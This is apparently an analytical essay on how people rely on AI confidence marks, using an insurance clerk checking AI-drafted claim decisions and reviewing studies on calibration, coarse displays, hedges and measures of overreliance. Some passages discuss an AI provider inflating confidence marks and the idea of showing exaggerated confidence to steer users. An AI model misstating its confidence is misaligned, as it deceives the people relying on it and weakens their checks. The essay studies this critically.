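The clerk is in a worse position than the programmer in the Confidence Game. She learns about drafts mainly by checking them, so a false "high" mark discourages the check that would reveal it. Her provider is therefore less likely to be caught bluffing than the agent in the game, unless the insurer audits a random sample of "high" drafts.

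Audits catch large distortions much sooner than small ones because, as Lovén and Tarkoma note, the number of outcomes needed to detect an inflation of size Δ is proportional to 1/Δ². If the provider marked every draft "high", accuracy among drafts marked "high" would fall by about 10 percentage points. Detecting that takes on the order of 100 audited drafts, or about 2,000 drafts in total at one audit for every 20. An inflation of one point would take 100 times as many. The insurer can also look for an unusual number of reports at or just above the level needed for acceptance, because exaggerated reports collect there under Lovén and Tarkoma's scheme.

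A more direct remedy is to have someone other than the seller estimate the AI's confidence. This removes the incentive to inflate only if the estimator doesn't depend on the seller for business. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) objects for this reason to letting AI developers choose their own safety auditors. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. His subject is the safety of the most advanced AI systems, but a company that sells confidence estimates to AI providers would have the same conflict of interest. The travel insurer should therefore choose and pay the estimator itself.

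An outside estimator may know less about the AI than its maker does, so its marks may be less accurate, but they don't have to be very accurate to be worth having. When the provider marks every draft "high", the clerk checks everything, at an expected cost of 1.31 per draft. If an outsider mismarked one in five strong drafts and one in five weak drafts, and the clerk followed the marks, her expected cost would be 1.11. The outsider's marks would stop helping her only if it mismarked about 39% of each kind. The insurer should pay at most the 0.20 saved per draft for such estimates, so they make more sense for a large insurer, which can spread the cost of building the estimator over many claims.

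## Choosing how to show uncertainty

Even with a good estimate of how likely each draft is to be right, the insurer has to decide what to show the clerk. It can show the estimate as it is or exaggerate it, give exact percentages or a few broad levels, and mark whole drafts or parts of them. It can also mark only the drafts that need attention.

### Honest and exaggerated confidence

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. The AI was right half the time, while people in a pilot solved about a quarter of the puzzles on their own. When the label fitted the answer (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), people's final answers were 20 percentage points more accurate than their first ones.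 When the label was reversed, the gain was only 2 points.

Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels calibrated, but those labels fit every answer, which is a much stricter standard than matching frequencies. Even with perfectly calibrated marks, 5% of the clerk's "high" drafts are wrong. Honest probabilities would therefore produce a mixture of the two results, with a gain between 2 and 20 points. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

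The experiment is better evidence of how readily people follow labels. The label fitted the answer in 8 of the 15 puzzles not marked medium confidence, barely better than chance. Nobody told the participants how reliable the labels were, yet they were far more likely to reject correct advice when it came with low confidence. They also rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale), while ratings for advice with fitting and misleading labels differed by only 0.12. A provider that surveys its customers could easily conclude that its AI should sound more confident.

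Some earlier work supports exaggerating an AI's confidence. According to Fregosi and colleagues, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou showed in 2022 that people sometimes make better decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is, because they misread probabilities. Nizri and colleagues found a similar effect in their rain-forecast experiment, where decisions improved when the forecasts allowed for such misreadings.

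These results are compatible with the puzzle experiment because its misleading labels ranked wrong answers above right ones, whereas a display that stretches every figure by the same rule keeps them in order. Suppose the clerk underreacts to the marks and moves her estimate only a fifth of the way from the overall average of 84.5% to the figure on the screen. An accurate figure of 95% raises her estimate to 86.6%, just below her threshold, so she checks every draft. If the screen shows 100% instead, her estimate rises to 87.6% and she accepts the "high" drafts. The exaggeration lowers her expected cost from 1.31 to 0.89 per draft.

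The benefit of exaggeration may not last. One in twenty drafts marked 100% is wrong, and finding a single error proves to her that the mark is false, whereas a 95% mark leads her to expect some errors. If she stops believing the marks, she goes back to checking everything, and confident errors can damage trust for a long time. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the gains from exaggeration may fade as people learn that the figures are not calibrated. Exaggeration would work longest in an office where nobody discovers the errors, so a lasting benefit would be a poor reason to recommend it.

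### A few broad levels or an exact percentage

Dreyfuss and Hoong propose calibrated coarsening, which is an honest way to counter underreaction. The user learns only which broad group a case belongs to. This discards information, so it can't help a perfectly rational user, but it can help someone who gives too much weight to her own opinion.

Suppose the clerk should accept drafts that are more than 87.5% likely to be right, but she checks every draft below 93%. When she sees 90%, she does a check that costs 1 and prevents an average loss of only 0.8. If the screen shows only that the draft is above 87.5%, and drafts in that group are right 95% of the time, she accepts it. The message is true, and she makes the same choice a rational clerk would make with the exact figure.

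Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real loan applications, ten with each display, and earned 10 cents for every right decision.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
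| Whether the probability was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the probability was above 70% | 67% |

The theory had predicted the 50% cut, because that is the point where someone who knew only the AI's figure would switch from refusing to approving. Specialists did 4 percentage points better with this cut than with the exact probability, or 3 after allowing for differences between applications, and decided about 7% faster. With cuts at 30% and 70%, they did about as well as with no AI, so a designer who picks a cut because it looks sensible may lose the whole benefit. For the clerk, who is deciding whether to check, the cut should be at 87.5%.

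Agarwal and colleagues found no such advantage for coarse signals in their fact-checking task. Their method uses a curve, V(x), which gives the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated probability x that it is true. They assume that this chance depends only on the probability shown, whatever rule produced it. A designer can then measure the curve once, by showing people exact probabilities, and use it to calculate how accurate they would be with any other display. The curve is a *sufficient statistic* because the designer needs no other information about how people think.

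The shape of the curve determines how fine the signal should be. Where it bends upwards, replacing several figures with their average lowers people's overall accuracy. Where it is straight, doing so makes no difference. The measured curve was close to three straight pieces, so Agarwal and colleagues predicted that three figures (24%, 57% and 81%) would serve almost as well as exact ones. They tested this on 2,000 new people, whose accuracy was 72.5% with three figures, 72.3% with exact figures and 68.9% with no AI prediction.

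The same reasoning shows why two marks can be enough for the clerk. If she chooses well, her expected cost follows one straight line below her threshold and another above it. Merging drafts at 90% with drafts at 100% doesn't change her average cost, since she accepts both. But if the designer merges equal numbers of drafts at 80% and 95%, the clerk's average cost rises from 0.95 to 1.25, because she can no longer check only the drafts at 80%.

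Coarsening helped the loan specialists but not the fact-checkers, most likely because of what each group knew. The AI had every detail the specialists saw, and they would have been right 82% of the time if they had followed it. A yes-or-no message left them less room to overrule it. The fact-checkers could search the web, and they often beat the AI on statements it was unsure about. Dreyfuss and Hoong also point out that the assumption behind V(x) fails when people and the AI draw on overlapping information. The clerk is between the two groups, since she reads the same file as the AI but can also call the airline.

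Broad levels have a drawback when users have different stakes. Suppose a colleague handles hospital bills, where a mistake costs 20, so her threshold for accepting a draft without checking it is 93.75%. She should check a draft that is 90% likely to be right, but if she knows only that it belongs to a group that is right 95% of the time, she will accept it. Her expected cost for that draft is 0.6 higher than if she had checked it.

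Another argument for vaguer signals is that precise ones make people lazy. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise predictions cut effort by nearly 40%, and people were more accurate overall with a less precise AI. In their own experiment, the loss of effort was smaller and mostly well placed. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true above 75%, seeing its figure made people about 11 percentage points less likely to use outside sources and cut the time they spent by 7 seconds. For figures between 25% and 75%, the drops were 3 points and 1 second. The researchers estimate that the lost effort made people's own information only slightly less accurate, and the clerk's marks are meant to save effort on strong drafts anyway.

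### Marking words and steps

The medical-question experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues suggests that detailed uncertainty marks can backfire, even though they should help a clerk find the mistake when the AI is unsure about only one of a dozen claims in a draft decision. Each participant answered eight questions. One group saw no uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the model's argument with a score for each step. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red, darker where the model was less sure.

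Word-level highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The increase was about the same for right answers (83% to 89%) and wrong ones (52% to 57%). Scores for each step did not change agreement, but participants checked less when they saw them, opening links on 32% of questions rather than 56% and searching the web on 25% rather than 34%. None of the displays made people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

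Poor scores may be partly to blame. The researchers deliberately left them uncalibrated, to reflect what current systems might show, and such scores are often too confident. Word-level scores also measure only how likely the model was to choose a particular word. A model can divide its probability between "physician" and "doctor" but give a high probability to a wrong dose. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that compared two kinds of highlighting. Programmers were more efficient when the highlights marked code that was likely to be wrong, but highlighting code that the model had been unlikely to generate did not help.

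The drop in link-clicking is harder to explain by the scores alone. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. If the clerk studies the AI's reasoning instead of calling the airline, she spends time on the draft but gets no independent evidence, so her check is worth less than she thinks. On a "low" draft, a check has to catch at least one error in four to be worthwhile, and rereading the AI's argument may well catch fewer.

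### Reasons for doubt

An AI may be unsure because the outcome is hard to predict from the facts it has, or because it has seen too few similar cases. Statisticians call the first *aleatoric* uncertainty and the second *epistemic* uncertainty. In the first experiment by Holstein and colleagues, 80 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from an AI, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers told half of them that the width of the range came from "data uncertainty" and told the other half that it came from "knowledge uncertainty".

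People relied less on the AI as its ranges grew wider, but the reason given for the uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance may have fallen faster when the reason was the AI's lack of knowledge (p = 0.08), but a larger sample is needed to tell. People also moved much less towards the AI's figure when their first estimate already lay within its range. A wide range can therefore reassure people that their first estimate was right, even though a range that wide would include most estimates.

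The experiment could not test the main practical use of the distinction, which is to suggest what kind of check will help, because participants had no way to check a price. If a file doesn't show whether a suitcase was lost or delayed, rereading it won't help, but the airline can supply the missing fact. If the AI has seen few claims from a small ferry company, a clerk who knows the company may spot the error by reading the same file. Suppose the AI's draft is right 60% of the time in both cases, and rereading catches 10% of errors in the first case and 80% in the second. Rereading then prevents an average loss of 0.4 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, at a cost of 1 each time. The clerk needs to know which case she has, and the label "airline's confirmation missing" would make that clearer than "data uncertainty".

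### Marking only some answers

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, and do so only when it is uncertain. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied such hedges in a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person describes a piece, and the AI picks one from a set that the person cannot see. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. Five groups saw the same moves with different information.

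| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

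With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped a lot, even without a signal of confidence, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges helped further when the researchers used the right answers to decide where to put them, but no real system has those answers. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, people accepted fewer right moves and did worse overall than with the description alone.

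On the moves in this study, the AI's uncertainty was no better than chance at distinguishing correct moves from incorrect ones. Poelitz and colleagues also found that models became less certain when instructions were vague, but hardly less certain when the set contained look-alike pieces, even though look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. An insurance AI with the same weakness would express uncertainty about a badly scanned receipt but not when it confused two similar policies.

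Bad hedges can be worse for the clerk than none. If the system placed hedges on 30% of her drafts at random, and she checked those and accepted the rest, her expected cost would be 1.48 per draft, compared with 1.31 for checking everything. Missing hedges also raise her expected cost, because the absence of a hedge is a signal too. If the system hedged on only half of the weak drafts, those without a hedge would be right 88.8% of the time, just enough for her to accept them all, and her expected cost would be 1.22 instead of 0.89.

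The wording of a hedge can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

General warnings have the opposite problem, since they appear on every answer. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that people often accept wrong answers from chatbots despite the standing notice that AI can make mistakes. They did not test such notices, but many of their participants already knew that AI makes mistakes, and those who saw no scores still agreed with about half of the wrong answers. They also cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers did reduce excessive trust. But the clerk cannot use a warning that never changes to decide which drafts to open. If she has been accepting everything, it can at most lead her to check everything, which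 saves her much less than good marks would.

The insurer could go further and let the AI decide the cases it is confident about without showing them to the clerk. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by having the AI decide every statement for which its figure was below 33% or above 69%, while people judged the rest with its figures shown. Overall accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people judged everything with exact figures. When the AI decided slightly more of the statements and people judged the rest without seeing its figures, accuracy was 74.7%, so almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the work.

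People can add less accuracy when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, connected to the web. The model alone gets 86.4% of the statements right. Accuracy would rise only to 86.7% if people decided the 14% of statements where they are likely to beat the model. It would fall to 83.0% if people saw the model's figures and decided every statement themselves.

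If the clerk's insurer approved all "high" drafts automatically, its expected cost would be 0.89, the same as under the separating policy, with no risk of lapses on those drafts. The insurer would then need audits to notice if the drafts' accuracy fell. It may also have to keep a person in charge. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that legal liability is a main reason American lenders still have people make the final decision on mortgages.

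### Displays for a separating policy

Where the clerk makes every decision, two marks are a sensible starting point, divided at her acceptance threshold. The threshold can differ between types of claim. If a mistake costs 3 on a suitcase and 20 on a hospital bill, and checks are otherwise the same, the thresholds should be about 58% and 94%. The marks could read "check" and "no check needed", which would mean the same thing to her on every claim even though the probabilities behind them differ. She should also be able to see how often drafts with each mark have been right, so she can allow for things the AI doesn't know, such as a clinic's history of forged bills.

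A "check" mark will be more useful if it comes with a precise statement of what the AI decided and which fact is in doubt. In the puzzle experiment, description alone cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points. The clerk can quickly compare "refused because the flight was under three hours late" with the airline's records. Her check then takes less effort and is more likely to find an error, so she has more reason to do it. The same screen should link to those records, and the AI's own argument should not replace them. But if a mistake causes a loss of 10 and she bears only 2 of it, she will also need a penalty for errors.

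The insurer should test the scores on its own claims before showing them to anyone, because the hedging experiment suggests that bad scores are worse than a good description with no scores. It should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. If an update made the "low" drafts right 90% of the time, a clerk following the unchanged display would still check them, and each check would cost 0.2 more than it saved.

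## Measuring reliance and trust calibration

The insurer has to decide how to measure whether a new display has helped, and some common measures could lead it to pick the worse display. Suppose it tries a different display in each of two offices. Clerks in the first office check 80% of drafts, chosen at random. Clerks in the second check every draft marked "low" and none marked "high". With the marks and costs of the running example, 15.5 of every 100 drafts are wrong, 3.5 of them marked "high" and 12 marked "low".

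| Measure | Office that checks 80% at random | Office that checks only "low" drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts checked | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong drafts accepted unread | 20% | 23% |
| Right drafts checked | 80% | 21% |
| Final decisions that are right | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Total cost per 100 drafts | 136 | 89 |

A manager who worries about blind acceptance would prefer the first office, even though its clerks ignore the marks and its costs are 50% higher. Any office can reduce blind acceptance by checking more, and can eliminate it by checking everything. A fall in blind acceptance therefore doesn't prove that trust has become better calibrated.

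The *verification rate* is the share of drafts that clerks check. It measures how much checking they do, but not whether they check the drafts that contain errors. The share of correct drafts checked measures the first office's wasted effort, but if this were the only measure, clerks who never check anything would score best.

Final accuracy is the most common measure, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 experiments. Here it slightly favours the first office, because it leaves out the effort of checking. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, instead recommends measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Clerks in both offices end up approving all the right drafts, and they catch 64% of the wrong ones in the first office and 62% in the second, so these rates would also favour the first office.

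Total cost, or net payoff, gives the right ranking because it counts both errors and checks. But it requires a figure for the cost of each, and it doesn't show why an office does badly.

### The difference in checking rates

To tell the offices apart, we can subtract the share of "high" drafts that clerks check from the share of "low" drafts that they check. The difference is 0 percentage points in the first office and 100 in the second. A near-separating clerk with a lapse rate of ε has a difference of 1 − 2ε. The marks help her only if ε is below about 0.39, which means a difference above about 22 points.

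Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure in their income experiment. Workers who saw no confidence scores switched to the model's prediction at about the same rate regardless of its confidence. Those who saw the scores switched more often when confidence was above 80%.

Researchers should also report the two checking rates separately, because the same difference between them can have different costs. A clerk who checks 60% of "low" drafts and no "high" ones has a cost of 115 per hundred drafts. A clerk who checks all "low" drafts and 40% of "high" ones has the same 60-point difference but a cost of 106.

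The measure is also valid only if the marks are informative and her threshold lies between them. A clerk who always follows random marks has a difference of 100 points, but her trust is not calibrated. If a mistake costs only 3, she should accept everything, so the best possible difference is 0.

The measure also doesn't count a clerk's use of her own knowledge, such as a clinic's history of forged bills. Researchers can include this by subtracting the percentage of right drafts she checks from the percentage of wrong drafts she checks. The difference is 0 points in the first office and 56 in the second. It can't reach 100 unless she somehow recognizes every wrong draft before she opens it.

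Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Beyond AI advice*, using signal detection theory. They calculate a person's *discrimination ability* (how well she distinguishes correct from incorrect advice) and her *response bias* (her general tendency to accept or reject advice). By their formulas, the first office has a discrimination ability of 0 and a strong bias towards rejection (0.84). The second has a discrimination ability of 1.55 and almost no bias.

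The data come from ten sets of decisions in fields such as medicine and misinformation. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and rejected its incorrect advice 80% of the time. These averages imply a discrimination ability of only about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6 towards rejection.

In most experiments on reliance, people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then may change their answer. Researchers can measure overreliance in two ways, with very different results. Suppose the AI gives ten wrong answers. A person had already made the same mistake on four of them, and she switches to the AI's answer on one of the other six. If overreliance means ending up with the AI's wrong answer, the rate is 5 in 10. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the first answer differed from the AI's, which makes the rate 1 in 6. The second figure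 is a better measure of the AI's influence, but researchers can't calculate it when people see the AI's answer before forming their own view.

### Asking people how much they trust the AI

Trust questionnaires are easy to run, but people don't always act on the opinions they report. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four. When the researchers later asked how likely these students were to follow its advice in real life, the average answer was 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had adopted its answer to the fifth question. The researchers had chosen, for each student, a fifth question they were unsure about, but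 calculated that only about 40% would have switched by chance.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 everyday users and found almost no correlation between their trust in chatbots and how often they double-checked the answers (r = 0.01). The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may misremember how often they check. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same response to every question, the correlation was −0.12, so a modest link is still possible.

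Questionnaires matched behavior more closely in the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026). People who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (r = 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29). Even so, trust explained only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

Questionnaires can reveal beliefs that behaviour doesn't show. Students in an experiment by Jones and colleagues noticed that the assistant was often wrong, but they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations. A user who suspects deception may need an independent audit before trusting the assistant again, whereas one who suspects poor ability may only need to see better results.

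### Separating two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by relying on the AI too much or too little overall and the loss caused by relying on it in the wrong cases. The framework was designed for people who choose between their own answer and the AI's, but it can be adapted to the choice between accepting the AI's answer and checking it.

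The clerk's lowest possible cost per hundred drafts is 131 without the marks, which she achieves by checking everything, and 89 with them. Guo and colleagues call the payoffs at these two points the *rational baseline* and the *rational benchmark*. The gap of 42 is the unit for measuring losses.

The method also needs the lowest cost for someone who accepts as many drafts as the clerks do but chooses them perfectly. The first office accepts 20 drafts in 100. A perfect chooser would accept 20 "high" drafts and check the other 50 "high" drafts and all 30 "low" ones, at a cost of

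20 × 0.5 + 50 × 1.1 + 30 × 1.8 = 119

The *reliance loss* is the gap between this cost and the benchmark, and the *discrimination loss* is the gap between the office's actual cost and this one. For the first office they are

(119 − 89) / 42 = 0.71 and (136 − 119) / 42 = 0.40

They add up to more than 1 because the office does worse than it would if it checked everything. A third office, which checks 30% of drafts at random, does even worse.

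| | Checks 80% at random | Checks 30% at random | Checks only "low" drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | 136 | 148 | 89 |
| Lowest cost with as many checks | 119 | 89 | 89 |
| Reliance loss | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0 |

The third office checks the right number of drafts, so all of its loss comes from checking the wrong ones. A manager has to interpret these figures carefully. Most of the first office's loss comes from checking too much, but if its clerks cut their checks to 30% and still chose at random, their cost would rise from 136 to 148. They have to start using the marks before they check less. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

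To calculate the benchmark from an experiment, a researcher finds the average payoff of each action for each signal, picks the better action and averages the resulting payoffs over all cases. To find the reliance loss, she ranks each participant's cases by how much better accepting is than the alternative, then accepts from the top of the list as many cases as the participant accepted. Repeating the calculation on random samples of the data shows how uncertain the results are.

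Finding the best action for each signal is easy with two marks but harder when the signal is a long text that appears only once. The best action for that text is whichever one turned out well, so the benchmark is unrealistically high. Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound on the achievable payoff and get a lower bound by grouping similar signals.

How researchers measure reliance can change what an experiment seems to show. Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with questions from the American law school admission test, and suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people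 recognize where the AI is likely to fail, instead of lowering their trust in general.

In other tasks, overall reliance matters more. One data set that Berger and colleagues used comes from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time. The participants would have done better by taking more of the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues analysed the same experiment and found that even a perfect decision-maker would gain little from combining the AI's answers with people's. When the gap between baseline and benchmark is that small, dividing by it makes minor losses look large, so researchers should also report the losses in points or money.

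### Regret and realised overreliance

The clerks in the second office accept 3.5 wrong drafts in every hundred without reading them, but their judgement is sound because checking the "high" drafts would not be worth it.

Biswas, whose population model includes both measures, therefore distinguishes overreliance from *regret*. Regret is the expected payoff a person loses by not choosing the best action, given the true probabilities. Suppose an AI's answers are right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and that accepting them unchecked is the best choice. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, the average overreliance score is

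0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15

Regret is zero because no other choice would have been better on average. The 0.15 comes entirely from bad luck that nobody could reasonably have avoided.

Biswas splits expected overreliance into this unavoidable part and a part due to departures from the best policy. The second part can be negative. In the first office, clerks accept 3.1 wrong drafts per hundred without reading them, which is 0.4 fewer than under the best policy, but their regret is 47.

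The two measures can also rank conditions differently. In Biswas's simulation of hard tasks, the overreliance score was 0.12 with a good AI and 0.28 with a poor one, while regret was 0.44 with the good AI and 0.17 with the poor one. People using the good AI relied on it even when their own answer would have been better. With the poor AI, they had little to gain from working alone, since they were often wrong too.

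In their work on conformal prediction, Hullman and colleagues also argue against judging decisions by how they turn out. A doctor may correctly conclude from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, even though the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Even if psoriasis had been more likely, testing for melanoma may have been right, because missing melanoma would be so much worse.

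Regret can be an unfair measure for someone who is still learning. The new clerk who starts with an estimate of 80% for "high" drafts checks the first six, and each check has an expected loss 0.6 higher than accepting the draft. Her total regret is 3.6, even though she reasoned perfectly from what she knew. It would be fairer to compare her with an ideal learner who had the same starting beliefs and saw the same outcomes.

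### What participants need to know

An experiment can show that people decided badly only if they had enough information to decide well. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) test for this by asking whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response from what the experimenters told participants. The paper was later published as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

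Suppose a study marks drafts "high" or "low" without telling participants how often drafts with each mark are right. One participant assumes that "low" drafts are right 90% of the time and accepts them. Another assumes 50% and checks them. Both choose sensibly given their assumptions, but a researcher who knows that the true figure is 60% would say the first participant overrelied on the AI.

A best answer exists only if participants know the accuracy of each mark, the cost of a check, how often a check finds an error and the loss from a mistake. If the accuracy of each mark is not stated, they need enough information to work it out, such as the AI's overall accuracy and how often each mark appears on right and wrong drafts.

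Hullman and colleagues examined 39 experiments on AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 gave participants enough information to justify such conclusions in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

Many studies also judged participants by a different rule from the one used to pay them. If a study pays only for correct decisions but the analysis deducts a point for each check, it will count many sensible checks as mistakes.

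With a well-specified task, researchers can begin to ask why the clerk made a bad decision. She may have started with the wrong idea of the AI's accuracy, misread the mark, failed to revise her estimate, or known the right probability and still made the wrong choice.

The obvious objection is that real users are never told a chatbot's accuracy or their own losses. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't already know, and some questions, such as political ones, may never have a settled answer. Without feedback, participants in their experiments followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. The researchers would have missed this problem if they had announced each assistant's accuracy at the start.

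Hullman and colleagues reply that withholding information does not recreate real life. A traveller on her way to a wedding knows why a late flight would be a disaster, while a participant who knows nothing about the payoffs has to guess what the researchers want. They accept that a vaguely specified experiment can still show that an AI raises accuracy, but it can't show that people's decisions were bad given what they knew.

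This reply is convincing about blame, but researchers still need to study people who lack information. An experiment can address both by telling one group how accurate each mark is and letting another learn this from experience. If only the second group does badly, the insurer should publish the marks' track record. If both do badly, the insurer needs a different display or different incentives.

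In the office, the insurer can audit a random sample of drafts and calculate how much the separating policy would save. This calculation doesn't depend on what the clerks know, so it measures the value of better reliance even if no clerk could have done better with the information she had.

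## What a pilot experiment can and cannot show

The evidence for the repeated mechanism comes from one pilot experiment with 180 participants. Doula and colleagues report that their mechanism increased verification and "sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong AI outputs". Arghal and colleagues summarize the pilot and add that, with the signalling rule fixed, per-item feedback and a scoring rule roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations.

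The abstract and this summary don't describe the task, the participants, the groups compared, what the signal looked like, how often the AI was wrong, what people gave up to check an answer, or how the scoring rule awarded points. They also omit the percentages behind "roughly halved" and any margin of error. The rate could have fallen from 40% to 20%, which is 20 fewer wrong answers accepted per hundred, or from 10% to 5%, which is only 5 fewer.

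The most modest conclusion is that the package of feedback and points changed what people did during the session. This is probably right if the pilot assigned people to groups at random and the analysis accounted for dropouts, but it isn't surprising. A scoring rule that deducts points for accepted errors gives people a reason to check. If the comparison group earned a flat fee, it had no financial reason to check, and a model of one person weighing the pros and cons of checking predicts the same result as a game-theoretic model. The finding still has some value because incentives don't always work. In the film-question experiment, for example, paying people for accuracy did not restore their willingness to say "I don't know".

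### Did the signal cause the change?

Doula and colleagues make the stronger claim that uncertainty acts as a strategic signal. If both groups saw the same signal, it cannot by itself explain why they behaved differently. The signal may have helped the feedback and points change people's behavior, but feedback alone could also have taught people that the AI was less reliable than they thought. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need groups that get the feedback and points without the signal.

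When an experiment tests several changes together, it is easy to credit the wrong one for the result. In *The AI is uncertain*, showing people the AI's uncertainty did not improve their performance over showing the recommendations alone. People became better at relying on themselves in the right cases when they were also given guidance about the AI's capabilities. Someone who compared only the full combination with plain recommendations might have credited the uncertainty display with this improvement.

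Few studies test the effect of outcome feedback on its own. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten gave any participants outcome feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't.

Their measure, *synergy*, is how much better the person and the AI do together than whichever does better alone, in standard deviations. Where the AI explained its answers, average synergy was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Where it gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These comparisons are between different studies, and the 0.30 is not clearly different from zero. But if confidence marks work like explanations, people may need feedback to learn how reliable the marks are. The marks and feedback together would then have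 a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

### Selective checking and lasting habits

Participants who checked more drafts regardless of how they were marked would also show more verification and less blind acceptance. Suppose the insurance clerks accept 40% of drafts unread, chosen at random, and then cut this to 20%, still at random. Blind acceptance of wrong drafts halves, but the expected cost per draft falls only from 1.41 to 1.36. If they instead check every "low" draft and about one in nine "high" drafts, they also accept 20% unread, but the expected cost falls to 0.94. To tell these cases apart, researchers need separate checking rates for each mark, or at least for right and wrong answers.

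People can check an AI's answers less often but more selectively. In the medical-question experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a score for each reasoning step searched the web less overall than people who saw no scores. They searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, while the group without scores showed no significant difference. Their checking may therefore have become more selective, though their answers were no more accurate.

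Doula and colleagues' main claim is that repeated use shapes a policy over time, which an average over the whole session cannot show. If checking rises in the first round, before any feedback, people are responding to the rules of the experiment. If it rises gradually on "low" answers and falls on "high" ones, they are probably learning. Of the ten studies with feedback that Berger, Burton and colleagues found, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The typical study in their sample had one session of about 30 trials.

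A lasting policy should also keep working after the feedback and points end. The clerk retains what she has learned about the marks when the feedback stops, at least until the AI changes. But if she bears only 2 of the total loss of 10 from a mistake, she no longer has a reason to check the "low" drafts once the points end. Researchers who saw her go back to accepting everything could wrongly conclude that she had failed to learn, when she only lacked an incentive to check.

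### Equilibrium and professional use

Showing that behaviour had reached an equilibrium would take still more evidence. Researchers would have to show that no participant could do better with another policy, given the marks, the costs and the AI's true accuracy. Stable choices would not be enough, since a clerk who never sees her mistakes may settle into accepting everything. If the signalling rule is fixed, the evidence would show only that users were playing a best response to it. An equilibrium between user and provider also requires a provider who can change the rule but would not gain by doing so.

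A larger sample of similar participants wouldn't show whether professionals would act the same way. Raees and Papangelis note that crowd workers give only a general picture of decisions with AI, and recommend also measuring reliance among people who know the field. About a third of the experiments in their review used a simulated AI. An insurance clerk has a queue, a manager, colleagues with their own habits and years of experience with dubious receipts. Her experience might make her checks more effective or make her overconfident, and the queue gives her a reason to skip checks.

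### How precise a study of this size can be

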